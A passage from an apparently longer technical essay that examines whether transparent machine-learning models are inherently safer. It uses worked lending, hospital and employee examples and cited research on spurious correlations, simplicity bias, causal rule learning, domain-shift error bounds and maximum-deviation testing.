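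The benefit therefore goes to people who can read the function and know enough about the subject to question it, and they may not be the model's users. Sokol and colleagues point out that interpretable models may remain largely opaque to people without technical training, who tend to be their main users. A loan officer who sees only the final score may find a GAM no clearer than a neural network, even if the GAM's developer can check each curve.

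## Whether simple functions exclude spurious components

According to premise 2, transparent functions exclude spurious components by their form, so nobody has to find them. Limiting a function's size does remove patterns that arose by chance in a small sample. But it does little against a correlation that is real in the training data and fails later, and it can favor that correlation if it is simple. More specific restrictions, such as deleting a feature, do exclude particular behaviors, though the same behavior can still arise in another way.

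### Three kinds of spurious pattern

Some patterns are accidents of the sample. Suppose a lender has records of ten past applicants and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss and unrelated to repayment. A given feature matches all ten repayment outcomes with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. With only ten features, the chance is about 1%. With 1,000 features and 30 applicants, it is about one in a million. Having fewer candidate functions or more examples makes such accidental matches less likely.

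Other patterns are real correlations that hold in some settings but not in others, such as the IBM team's pattern about employees from acquired firms. More records from the same years would only have confirmed that pattern. A limit on size would not have excluded it either, because one short condition in a rule list is enough to identify those employees.

A feature can also predict an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer reading predicts storms across places and years, and relying on it is harmless unless someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where altitude lowers the reading. A non-causal feature is therefore a spurious component only if the conditions of use break its link with the outcome. In lending, this may happen when applicants learn which feature the lender rewards and change it without becoming more likely to repay. Training error does not distinguish causes from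 other predictive features, so an algorithm that minimizes training error and function size together does not specifically favor causes.

Limiting complexity can even introduce a spurious component. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves this for linear regression, one of the most transparent methods. In the paper's setting, the label depends only on core features, such as the object in a photograph. The spurious features, such as the background, are correlated with the core features but add no information about the label once the core features are known. With enough examples and no complexity penalty, the learned weights equal the true weights plus an error caused by noise in the labels. This error averages to zero, so on average the model does not rely on the spurious features.

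Developers often add a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, because it tends to reduce the error on new cases. But squaring makes one large weight more expensive than two moderate ones, so the penalty favors spreading the weight over correlated features. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the true weights are 1 and 0 and data are unlimited, the penalized weights are

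$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}\qquad w_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and no penalty, the two weights are 1 and 0. They are 0.81 and 0.14 at λ = 0.1, and 0.53 and 0.25 at λ = 0.5.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the λ with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty by test error will therefore choose a model with a spurious component, even though the class contains a model without one. In the two-feature example, a penalty on the number of features would do better because it would keep only the core feature, provided that feature is recorded accurately. If the record is noisy, the spurious feature helps recover the lost information and may reduce the error enough to outweigh its penalty.

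### Forbidding a behavior or making it visible

Some restrictions make a behavior impossible to express. If a developer deletes the applicants' postcodes from the data, no function in the class can use them. A monotonicity constraint stops the prediction from moving in the wrong direction as a feature increases. A GAM without interaction terms cannot give income a different effect for young and old applicants. These restrictions are truly comparable to leaving hydrogen out of an airship, because they apply to every function in the class before training starts, whether or not anyone inspects the trained model.

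Requiring a model to be readable does not by itself exclude spurious components. Some short rule lists use the acquisition pattern and others don't, and the algorithm may return either kind. If it returns a list that uses the pattern, protection depends on a person finding the rule and removing it. Critics can object that this is an audit, which is a procedural safeguard rather than inherently safe design.

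A defender could reply that every inherently safe design depends on someone's judgment at some point. Airships avoid hydrogen because an engineer knew that it burns. Inherent safety means that nobody has to stay vigilant afterwards, and a corrected rule list meets this standard. Once the inspector has deleted the bad rule, it cannot come back through neglect, whereas neglected fire insulation can fall off.

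The reply is right about the corrected model, but the engineer needs only one fact about hydrogen for all airships, whereas the inspector has to look for unknown faults in each newly trained model. A lender that retrains its model every month may get the same bad rule back each time. To prevent this, the developers have to restrict the class of functions based on what the inspector found, for instance by deleting the feature or constraining its effect in all later training. Reading the model is then a way to discover the hazard, and the new restriction is the inherently safe design.

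### What a monotonicity constraint changes

An invented example shows how much effect such a restriction can have. A lender has records of 750 loans and wants to predict default from the number of payments an applicant has missed in the past. When it made those loans, it accepted applicants with three or more missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and the relatives often paid. The lender has since stopped asking for guarantors, and the records do not show who had one.

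| Missed payments | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Prediction with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 50 | 4 | 8% | 16% |

An unconstrained model learns the observed default rates, so it predicts a lower risk for a person with three missed payments than for a person with one. If the lender requires that the predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise, the best fit by squared error merges the two groups that are in the wrong order and assigns both their joint default rate of 16% (24 defaults in 150 loans).

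The constraint has made the reversal impossible, but it has not made the predictions correct, because a monotonicity constraint fixes only the direction of an effect and the model still estimates its size from the data. If 30% of people with three or more missed payments default when they have no guarantor, the model still understates their risk by 14 percentage points. The prediction for people with two missed payments has become worse, falling from 20% to 16%, because the misleading records now affect that group too.

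Developers also need to know the right direction in advance, because the training error barely helps them find it. In this example, the constraint raises the average squared error only from 0.0797 to 0.0804. If the lender had kept its guarantors, the reversal would have been real, and the constraint would have doubled the predicted risk of 50 reliable borrowers.

The constraint also applies only when the other features stay the same. If the data include the branch that made each loan, and one branch handled all the guaranteed loans, the model can satisfy the constraint on missed payments and attribute the low risk to that branch instead.

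### How a dropped feature returns through a proxy

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature. In a second invented example, 200 of a company's 1,000 employees came from an acquired firm and have contracts that discourage them from leaving. In the training data, 2% of them resign, compared with 15% of everyone else. The developers know the contracts will soon expire, so they delete the record of who came from the acquired firm.

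However, 160 of the 200 work in the north office, along with 40 other employees. The office has no effect on resignations, but its resignation rate in the data is

$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 15\%=4.6\%$$

In the other offices, where 40 of the 800 employees came from the acquired firm, the resignation rate is 14.35%. The model therefore learns to predict a lower risk of resignation for employees in the north office. The difference between the offices is 9.75 percentage points, three-quarters of the 13-point difference the developers wanted to remove. Once the contracts expire and everyone resigns at the same 15% rate, the model will understate the risk in the north office by more than ten points.

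Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice to exclude non-causal features, the developers should also delete the office. But they would first have to recognize it as a proxy, and an employee's start date, manager or job title may contain the same information. The rule "north office: low risk" is easy to read, but it is harder to recognize as a mistake than a rule about acquisitions, because offices often do differ in how many people leave.

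A transparent model offers a better solution here. The developers can leave the acquisition record in the data during training, so that the model attributes the whole difference to it rather than to the office. Afterwards they can remove that term by treating everyone as if they had not come from the acquired firm. The model then predicts 15% for all employees, which is correct once the contracts expire. An additive model makes this easy because each feature has its own term. But the developers have to know which feature is unreliable, and the data must include it.

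### When the spurious feature is the simplest one

The main argument against premise 2 is that simple functions may be the ones that use spurious features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple function that uses only color gets nearly every photo right except those of polar bears, while a function that uses shape would be more reliable but much more complex. Training methods tend to find simple functions, and many researchers had used this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain why neural networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues tested whether it also makes networks ignore useful features.

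They built artificial datasets and measured each feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side and all negative examples on the other. A five-slab feature needs four, because positive and negative examples alternate in five bands. One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label.

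To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled some of them to break their connection with the label. They then measured how well the network ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.5, but shuffling all the slab features at once left it at 1.0. The network ignored the slab features completely, even when there were 249 of them. It could have learned them, because when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

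The result was the same with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue. In another experiment, the linear feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still relied on the linear feature, and their accuracy on new cases was about 95%.

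Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple, and they tested no transparent models. But many methods for building transparent models explicitly favor simple ones. Suppose an algorithm selects the tree with the lowest score, where the score is the tree's error plus 0.02 for each leaf. The data contain a linear feature that is right 95% of the time and a seven-slab feature that is always right. A tree that asks one question about the linear feature has two leaves and scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. A perfect tree on the seven-slab feature needs six questions and seven leaves, so it scores 0.14. The algorithm therefore selects the less accurate tree. A limit of six leaves would also rule out the perfect tree, however many examples there were.

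Morwani, Batra and colleagues later proved a similar result for a broader family of data in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). If the features are independent once the label is known, and a straight boundary can separate the classes on just one of them, then under certain technical conditions a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only that feature.

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network to label photos that each came with a handwritten digit. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with automobiles and cats. When Du later combined digits and photos freely, the network classified 99.73% of the images with a 1 as "automobile" or "cat", and it labeled 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. Du compares this to a decision tree that splits on the digit first and the photo second. Retraining the network's last layer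 on the new combinations raised its accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well below the 87.75% of a network trained on photos alone.

Some evidence suggests that the simplest models suffer less from this problem than deep networks. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarizes research in which a network's choice of features depended on how reliably each feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which nonlinear networks, especially deep ones, were biased toward easily available features, while linear models were not.

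Linear models are not immune, however. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) includes an experiment with a linear model and only two features. The label y is +1 or −1, and so is a spurious attribute a, which equals the label with probability α. The core feature is $\beta_c y$ and the spurious feature is $\beta_s a$, so the two β values set how strong each signal is. The experiment found that the model's behavior changes according to whether

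$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

Suppose the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength 2, and the attribute matches the label in 95% of cases. The left side is then 1.8, which is greater than 1. If all weights start at zero, the first training step gives the core and spurious features weights in the ratio 1 to 1.8. For an exception with y = +1 and a = −1, the score is 1 × 1 − 1.8 × 2 = −2.6, so the model gets the label wrong even though the core feature alone determines the correct label.

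With enough further training and no penalty on the weights, this model would learn to rely on the core feature. Once the model fits the examples that follow the shortcut well, they have less and less influence, so the exceptions determine most of the later changes. *When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes the same mechanism for neural networks capable enough to learn the harder feature. Developers who stop training early, or add a ridge penalty to keep the weights small, may lose this benefit.

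### When smaller models do better

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that smaller models can rely less on spurious features. They compared small models with overparameterized ones, which have so many parameters that they can fit every training example. One task was to tell whether a person in a photo was blond, using CelebA, a dataset in which few blond people are men. The other was to tell water birds from land birds, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water.

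The researchers divided each dataset by label and spurious attribute into four groups, such as blond men or water birds on land. They judged a model by its worst-group error, the error in the group where it did worst. During training they gave all four groups the same total weight, so the few blond men together counted as much as the many women with other hair colors. They also ran a simulation with artificial data. The table shows the worst-group error on new cases.

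| Data | Best small model | Overparameterized models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by memorization. In their simulation, 300 of the 3,000 training examples were exceptions to the spurious pattern. The core features were much noisier than the spurious ones, and the settings imply that even the best classifier using core features would misclassify about 16% of examples, or 476. An overparameterized model can fit the whole training set by following the spurious features and memorizing the 300 exceptions, or by following the core features and memorizing about 476 examples. Training favors the solution with less memorization, so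 the model uses the spurious features and fails on new exceptions.

A small model cannot memorize the exceptions. The weighting gives them half of the total weight, so following the spurious features would produce a weighted error of about 50%. Following the core features would produce about 16%, so the small model learns those. Without the weighting, the error would be 10% for the spurious features and 16% for the core features, and the small model would do better by following the spurious ones. This fits the results on the real images, where models of every size had high worst-group error unless the groups were weighted.

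Small size therefore helped only in combination with information about which examples were exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by using that information to discard examples from the larger CelebA groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large model trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on all the data with weighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. In the simulation, large models also did best once the researchers removed the signal from the spurious features.

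None of the small models was transparent. The CelebA model was a narrow neural network, and the Waterbirds model combined 90 random mixtures of features from another network. The experiments therefore tested the effect of model size, and their relevance to rule lists and small decision trees depends on the argument about memorization.

Developers often lack the group labels that the weighting requires. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image networks when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is very strong. They found that labeling the groups by hand was often infeasible and that an automated tool worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The data for choosing between models contained so few exceptions to the correlation that the choice became unreliable.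 Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally worked better than the alternatives. Developers can therefore remove some spurious components from opaque models too, but without the kind of guarantee that deleting a feature provides.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Shah and colleagues found that a preference for simplicity leads models to rely on the spurious feature, while Sagawa and colleagues found that small models can avoid doing so. In Shah's main datasets, the simple feature had no exceptions, so training did not penalize relying on it, and the alternative required a more complex boundary. In Sagawa's simulation, by contrast, the core and spurious features were equally easy to learn but differed in noise, and training gave extra weight to exceptions to the spurious feature.

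Limiting a model's capacity can prevent it from memorizing the exceptions to a bad rule. This helps if a good rule is simple enough for the limited model to learn and the exceptions carry enough weight in training. If the good rule is too complex, the model can learn only the bad one.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put both effects into one calculation. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has to include the model itself and whatever information the model's predictions leave out:

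$$\text{total length}=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to imperfect predictions. L(p) does not depend on N, but the total number of extra bits grows with it. Minimizing the total number of bits therefore favors a simple model when there are few examples and a more accurate one when there are many.

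Suppose the learner can choose among three models. The figures are invented.

| Model | Bits for the model | Extra bits per label | Best when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 50 | 0.5 | below 6,500 |
| Robust rule | 2,000 | 0.2 | between 6,500 and 180,000 |
| Robust rule plus complex cues about the setting | 20,000 | 0.1 | above 180,000 |

The learner chooses the robust rule only when it has an intermediate amount of data. With little data it chooses the shortcut, and with a very large amount it chooses the most complex model, which is the most accurate on the training distribution but may fail in a new setting where the cues are different.

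Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's color was a simple but unreliable shortcut, and networks switched from color to shape as the training set grew. In another, pixel patterns at the edge of the image revealed the setting, and networks eventually switched from shape to these patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the calculation assumes that the competing models use entirely separate features, which real models rarely do, and the observed switches were gradual.

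They did not test classes with a fixed size limit, but the same arithmetic applies. In the table above, a limit of 5,000 bits would exclude the complex cues even with millions of examples, and still allow the robust rule. A limit of 1,000 bits would allow only the shortcut, regardless of the amount of data. A size limit therefore cannot exclude a spurious component that is simpler than the robust rule without excluding that rule too. Premise 2 holds in general only if spurious patterns are more complex than reliable ones, and in the examples of swans, digits and acquired employees they are not.

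### Why a readable function is not a causal one

Developers could avoid many of these failures if they knew which features cause the outcome. A transparent model shows exactly how each feature changes the prediction, but it doesn't show which features are causes. The algorithm selects the function for its accuracy, and a feature can improve accuracy because it causes the outcome, results from it, or is correlated with another cause.

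Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, point out that the ease of interpreting rule-based models can mislead people about whether the models contain spurious components. They modified the Set Covering Machine, an algorithm that learns a short list of conditions and predicts "yes" only if all of them hold. Nothing in the original algorithm prevents a condition from being spurious. Their version adds a test that requires data from several settings, such as different hospitals. It relies on the idea that the relation between an outcome and its causes should be the same everywhere, while other relations may vary.

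Suppose the algorithm is used to predict whether a patient has an infection. One candidate condition is that the patient shared a room with an infected person. Among patients who did not, 4% are infected at each of two hospitals, so the algorithm accepts the condition. Another candidate is that the patient takes antibiotics, which is an effect of having the infection. Among patients who do not take them, 2% are infected at the first hospital and 20% at the second, where doctors prescribe later. The infection rate in this group depends on the hospital, so the algorithm rejects the condition. It stops adding conditions when the infection rate among patients who meet all the accepted conditions no longer depends on the hospital.

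Godon and colleagues prove that a model that passes these tests includes every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. The proof assumes that the true relation has the form of such a list, apart from noise, and that the setting never affects the outcome directly. The second assumption would fail if one hospital were dirtier than the others and the data did not record this. In practice, the algorithm also depends on statistical tests, which can be wrong when there is little data. On real datasets, it tended to identify more causal features than the original algorithm.

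The model's simple form did help. Because the model is a list of conditions, Godon and colleagues could test the conditions one at a time. A more general method has to test every possible set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. But the information that separated causes from other features came from comparing settings, and a rule list trained on data from a single hospital would not have it.

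Knowing the causes also matters to people who want to change the outcome. Suppose a lender offers a course on managing money that helps people miss fewer payments, which makes them less likely to default. A GAM that includes both course attendance and the number of missed payments may show a flat curve for attendance, because missed payments already account for the course's whole effect. The curve accurately describes the model's predictions, but a reader might conclude that the course is useless.

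*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) combines transparent models with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The method fits a separate GAM or short formula for each variable, using only that variable's direct causes, instead of fitting one model with all the features. In the lender's case, one model predicts missed payments from the course, and another predicts default from missed payments. To estimate the effect of the course, the lender runs the first model and feeds its result into the second. If the course reduces missed payments from two to one, and this lowers the predicted default rate from 20% to 12%, the estimated benefit is eight percentage points.

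Zapata Gonzalez reports that such models were competitive with others in both prediction and these what-if estimates. If prediction is the only aim, a model that uses all available features, including spurious ones, may be more accurate as long as conditions stay the same.

The graph has to come from experts, an algorithm that infers it from data, or both, and Zapata Gonzalez accepts that nobody can confirm in practice that it is exactly right. He nonetheless argues for using one because it lets others see the developers' assumptions. If careful people are more likely both to take the course and to pay on time, the arrow from the course to missed payments may be wrong. The two models would still predict a benefit of eight points, and every curve in them would be readable.

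## How transparent models behave on unfamiliar inputs

Premise 1 matters most when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. As Varshney and Alemzadeh pointed out, its behavior on such inputs depends only on the choice of the function class H, whether or not that class is transparent. A linear model continues in a straight line, and a decision tree repeats the prediction of its outermost leaf.

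Suppose a lender only has records of applicants whose debts are at most 60% of their yearly income, and the default rate rises steadily from 5% at a debt ratio of 20% to 15% at a ratio of 60%. For an applicant with a ratio of 200%, a linear model predicts a default rate of 50%, while a tree whose last split is at a ratio of 50% predicts about 14%. Anyone can work out both predictions in advance, but the records don't show which is closer to the true rate. Transparency makes it much easier to find a model's most extreme predictions on such inputs, but there is little evidence that it makes those predictions more accurate.

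### An upper limit on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error outside the setting that supplied its training data. They call that setting the source domain S and the setting of use the target domain T. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of cases that h gets wrong in each, then for every function h in the class

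$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error in the source domain.

The second term measures the difference between the two domains, but only as far as it affects functions in H. Any two functions in H disagree about some set of cases, and that set may be more common in one domain than in the other. Half of the HΔH divergence (pronounced "H-delta-H") is the largest such difference over all pairs of functions:

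$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\left|P_S(h\neq h')-P_T(h\neq h')\right|$$

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single function in H has across both domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\left(\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right)$$

If λ is large, no function in the class does well in both domains, so training on the source is unlikely to produce a good model for the target.

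To prove the limit, let g be the function with the lowest total error across the source and target domains. In the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. The share of cases on which they disagree can be higher in the target than in the source, but by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(g)$. Adding these up gives the limit.

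Removing functions from H cannot raise the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of functions in H, but it also cannot lower λ, which is a minimum over the functions in H.

For example, suppose a model decides which patients to admit to a hospital, using only whether they have a fever and whether they are over 65. A patient needs admission if either is true. At both the source and the target hospital, half of the patients in each age group have a fever. However, 10% of patients at the source hospital are over 65, compared with 60% at the target hospital. The large class contains all 16 possible rules for the two features. The small class contains only the four rules that don't use age: admit patients with a fever, admit patients without one, admit everyone or admit no one.

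| | All 16 rules | Four rules without age |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the best rule | 0% | 5% |
| Half the divergence | 50% | 0% |
| λ | 0% | 35% |
| Upper limit on target error | 50% | 40% |
| Actual target error | 0% | 30% |

In the large class, two rules can disagree about exactly the patients over 65, whose share differs by 50 percentage points between the hospitals. In the small class, two rules can disagree only about everyone, no one, the patients with a fever, or the patients without one. Each of these groups makes up the same share of patients at both hospitals, so the divergence is zero. But the best small rule, which admits patients with a fever, misses patients over 65 who have no fever. They make up 5% of patients at the source hospital and 30% at the target hospital, so λ, the sum of the two error rates, is 35%.

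The small class has the lower limit even though its model makes far more mistakes. Patients' ages have still changed, but the functions in the small class can't respond to that change, so its effect shows up in λ instead of the divergence.

Developers who shrink the class can easily overlook the rise in λ, because they need correct labels from the target hospital to calculate it. They can see the divergence fall without any labels, because they estimate it by looking for the rule that best tells the two hospitals' patients apart. Here, the rule "over 65 means the target hospital" is wrong for 10% of the source patients and 40% of the target patients, and subtracting both rates from 100% gives the 50% in the table.

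Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the limit. This term depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 4 for the sixteen rules and 2 for the four. With 10,000 unlabeled patients from each hospital and 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 36 percentage points for the sixteen rules and 26 for the four. A smaller class reduces this term too, but the term still makes both limits too loose to predict how either model will perform.

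### The maximum-deviation method

A limit on average error may also hide a few grossly wrong predictions. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore proposed searching for the input on which a model differs most from one that people already trust. The group works at IBM and includes Varshney, and its aim was to put the qualitative argument for transparent models into numbers. The search solves

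$$\max_{x\in C}\;D(f(x),f_0(x))$$

Here f is the model under assessment and $f_0$ is the reference model, which represents expected behavior and which the assessor regards as safe. D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, for example as the difference between their predicted probabilities. C is the certification set, which should contain every input the model might conceivably receive.

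Wei and colleagues suggest three sources of reference models. Some fields have used a simple score for decades, such as the FICO credit score or the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk. In others, experts can check a transparent model trained on data, as process engineers do with decision trees in semiconductor manufacturing. The third source is a model that has already passed extensive testing. The maker of an approved medical device, for example, could compare an updated version with the approved one.

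The certification set includes unlikely inputs as long as they are possible, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. It may also cover groups missing from the training data, such as women when a model was trained only on data from men. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues let each numerical feature of every test case vary by up to r standard deviations. With r = 0, the search covers only the test cases, and as r grows, it expands to cover every possible input.

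### Why the search is easy for trees and GAMs

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs, such as everyone under 40 with an income above $30,000, and makes the same prediction for all of them. If f and $f_0$ are both trees, the algorithm only has to compare the predictions of leaves whose boxes overlap. If the trees have eight and ten leaves, it needs at most 80 comparisons to compare them on every possible input.

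A GAM adds up the contributions of its features, so the algorithm can find the extremes of each feature's curve separately. If the reference model is a tree, its prediction is constant within each leaf, so the algorithm compares that prediction with the GAM's highest and lowest predictions in the leaf.

This invented GAM uses a patient's age and temperature to predict their risk of dying. It starts from log-odds of −2.0. Being under 40 subtracts 1.0, being 40 to 69 adds nothing, and being 70 or older adds 1.5. A temperature below 35 °C subtracts 0.5, one between 35 and 38 °C adds nothing, and one above 38 °C adds 1.0. The reference tree uses only temperature and has three leaves.

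| Temperature | Tree's prediction | GAM's lowest prediction (under 40) | GAM's highest prediction (70 or older) | Largest deviation in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35 °C | 40% | 3% | 27% | 37 points |
| 35 to 38 °C | 10% | 5% | 38% | 28 points |
| Above 38 °C | 30% | 12% | 62% | 32 points |

For a cold patient under 40, the GAM's log-odds are −2.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −3.5, or a risk of 3%. The tree predicts 40%, and the gap between the two predictions is the maximum deviation. A doctor reviewing the case would suspect the GAM, since such a low body temperature is dangerous at any age. The GAM's temperature curve may slope the wrong way at low temperatures because the training data had few cold patients.

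A person could have checked all nine combinations for two features. With 20 features and 32 steps per curve, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the algorithm needs to check at most 640 steps for each leaf of the reference tree.

The search is harder for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. An input falls into one leaf of every tree, so the algorithm has to consider combinations of leaves that all overlap. Each complete combination gives a deviation that occurs for some input, which is a lower bound on the maximum. For an upper bound, the algorithm takes a partial combination and adds the worst leaf from each remaining tree, even if these added leaves don't overlap with one another. It can then drop partial combinations that cannot beat the largest deviation found so far. Wei and colleagues stopped any search that had not finished after two hours and reported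 its bounds.

Other kinds of models may require searching by trial. After q queries, the simple regret is the gap between the true maximum deviation and the largest one the search has found. If both models are black boxes, known results limit the regret to something proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(\upsilon+2)}$$

where υ is higher when the maximum is harder to locate. For two interpretable models, Wei and colleagues assume that the input space divides into a small number π of known pieces, and that the models change only gradually within each piece. With k features, the limit is then proportional to

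$$\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{\beta/(k+2\beta)}$$

where β describes how gradual the change is. They argue that this is better because υ can be much larger than k/β for black boxes. If only one of the two models is interpretable, they find no improvement over two black boxes.

Even at the better rate, halving the limit takes 4,096 times as many queries with ten features and β = 1. The exact methods for trees and GAMs are therefore much more useful in practice. They also work on models too large for a person to follow. For example, an algorithm can find the extremes of a GAM with 500 curves.

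### What the searches found

One of Wei and colleagues' case studies used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It assessed a GAM against a reference model, a tree with eight leaves. As the certification set grew, the largest deviations shifted to people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The GAM's curve for capital losses dips strangely in that range, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues call the dip a possible artifact that deserves investigation. The search found it automatically, though a person might also have noticed it on a plot.

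In another hypothetical case, a bank trusts a small decision tree for mortgage approvals and is considering replacing it with a GAM. The GAM's predicted probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had requested preapproval and had a debt-to-income ratio above 52%. The tree gave these applicants a low probability because of their debts, while the GAM weighted the preapproval request heavily in their favor. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction here.

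The largest deviation in the other direction suggested a fault in the tree. One of the tree's leaves gave every applicant in it a 65.2% probability of approval. The GAM's prediction fell furthest below that for applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of 52%, an income of at most $28,500 and a loan slightly larger than the value of the home. Wei and colleagues think an expert might prefer the GAM here, because its predictions vary among applicants in the same leaf.

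Simpler models did not always have smaller deviations. On the census data, the upper bound for a random forest fell as the number of trees grew, possibly because averaging makes the predictions smoother. The true maximum may not have followed the same trend, since good lower bounds were harder to find for large forests. On data from the company Lending Club, the upper bound stayed at about 0.7. For single trees on the mortgage data, the deviation was small with ten leaves and rose rapidly with more.

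Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, deviated much more than a GAM on the Lending Club data. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for every unit of a feature, without limit. Suppose each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio subtracts 0.01 from the log-odds of repayment. A ratio of 999%, the highest the search reached, would then lower a 90% repayment probability to about 0.04%. The GAM's curve was flat from a ratio of 27.8% upward, so higher ratios had no further effect.

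On the census data, accuracy at first rose as the models became more complex, while the maximum deviation grew moderately or not at all. Beyond some point, accuracy stopped rising but the deviation kept growing. In that range, a developer could choose a simpler model without losing accuracy on ordinary test cases.

### Limits of the method

The results depend on the reference model. If it is wrong in the same way as the model being assessed, the deviation will be small and the search will miss the fault. Wei and colleagues also warn that someone could choose a reference model to hide a safety problem.

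A large deviation isn't necessarily harmful, either. In the invented hospital example, the GAM and the tree differ by 32 points for a feverish patient over 70, most likely because the tree doesn't use age. Wei and colleagues therefore regard maximum deviation as a reason to investigate further, and advise against choosing a model by minimizing it.

The search may also include people who could not exist. On the census data, some of the extreme cases were female husbands, because the certification set allowed any combination of categories. Such cases can make the maximum deviation larger than any that could occur in reality. Limiting the set to the test data can make the maximum too small. On the mortgage data, the deviations of the GAM and logistic regression were larger once the search moved beyond the test cases.

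For neural networks, Wei and colleagues leave a dedicated method to future work. Existing verification tools check one network at a time, usually only for small changes around a given input. A post hoc explanation might seem to offer a way around this, because an algorithm could search a simple model $\hat{f}$ that approximates the network. If D satisfies the triangle inequality, then

$$\max_{x\in C}D(f(x),f_0(x))\le\max_{x\in C}D(f(x),\hat{f}(x))+\max_{x\in C}D(\hat{f}(x),f_0(x))$$

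The last term is easy to calculate, but the middle one requires a guarantee that the explanation's output is close to the network's on every input. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provides this guarantee. This supports Rudin's objection that users of an explanation don't know where it is wrong.

### Accuracy on the line

Being able to find a model's extreme predictions would matter less if simple models were also more accurate in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 image models before and after a distribution shift. The models included deep networks and much simpler methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbors, which labels an image using the labels of the most similar training images.

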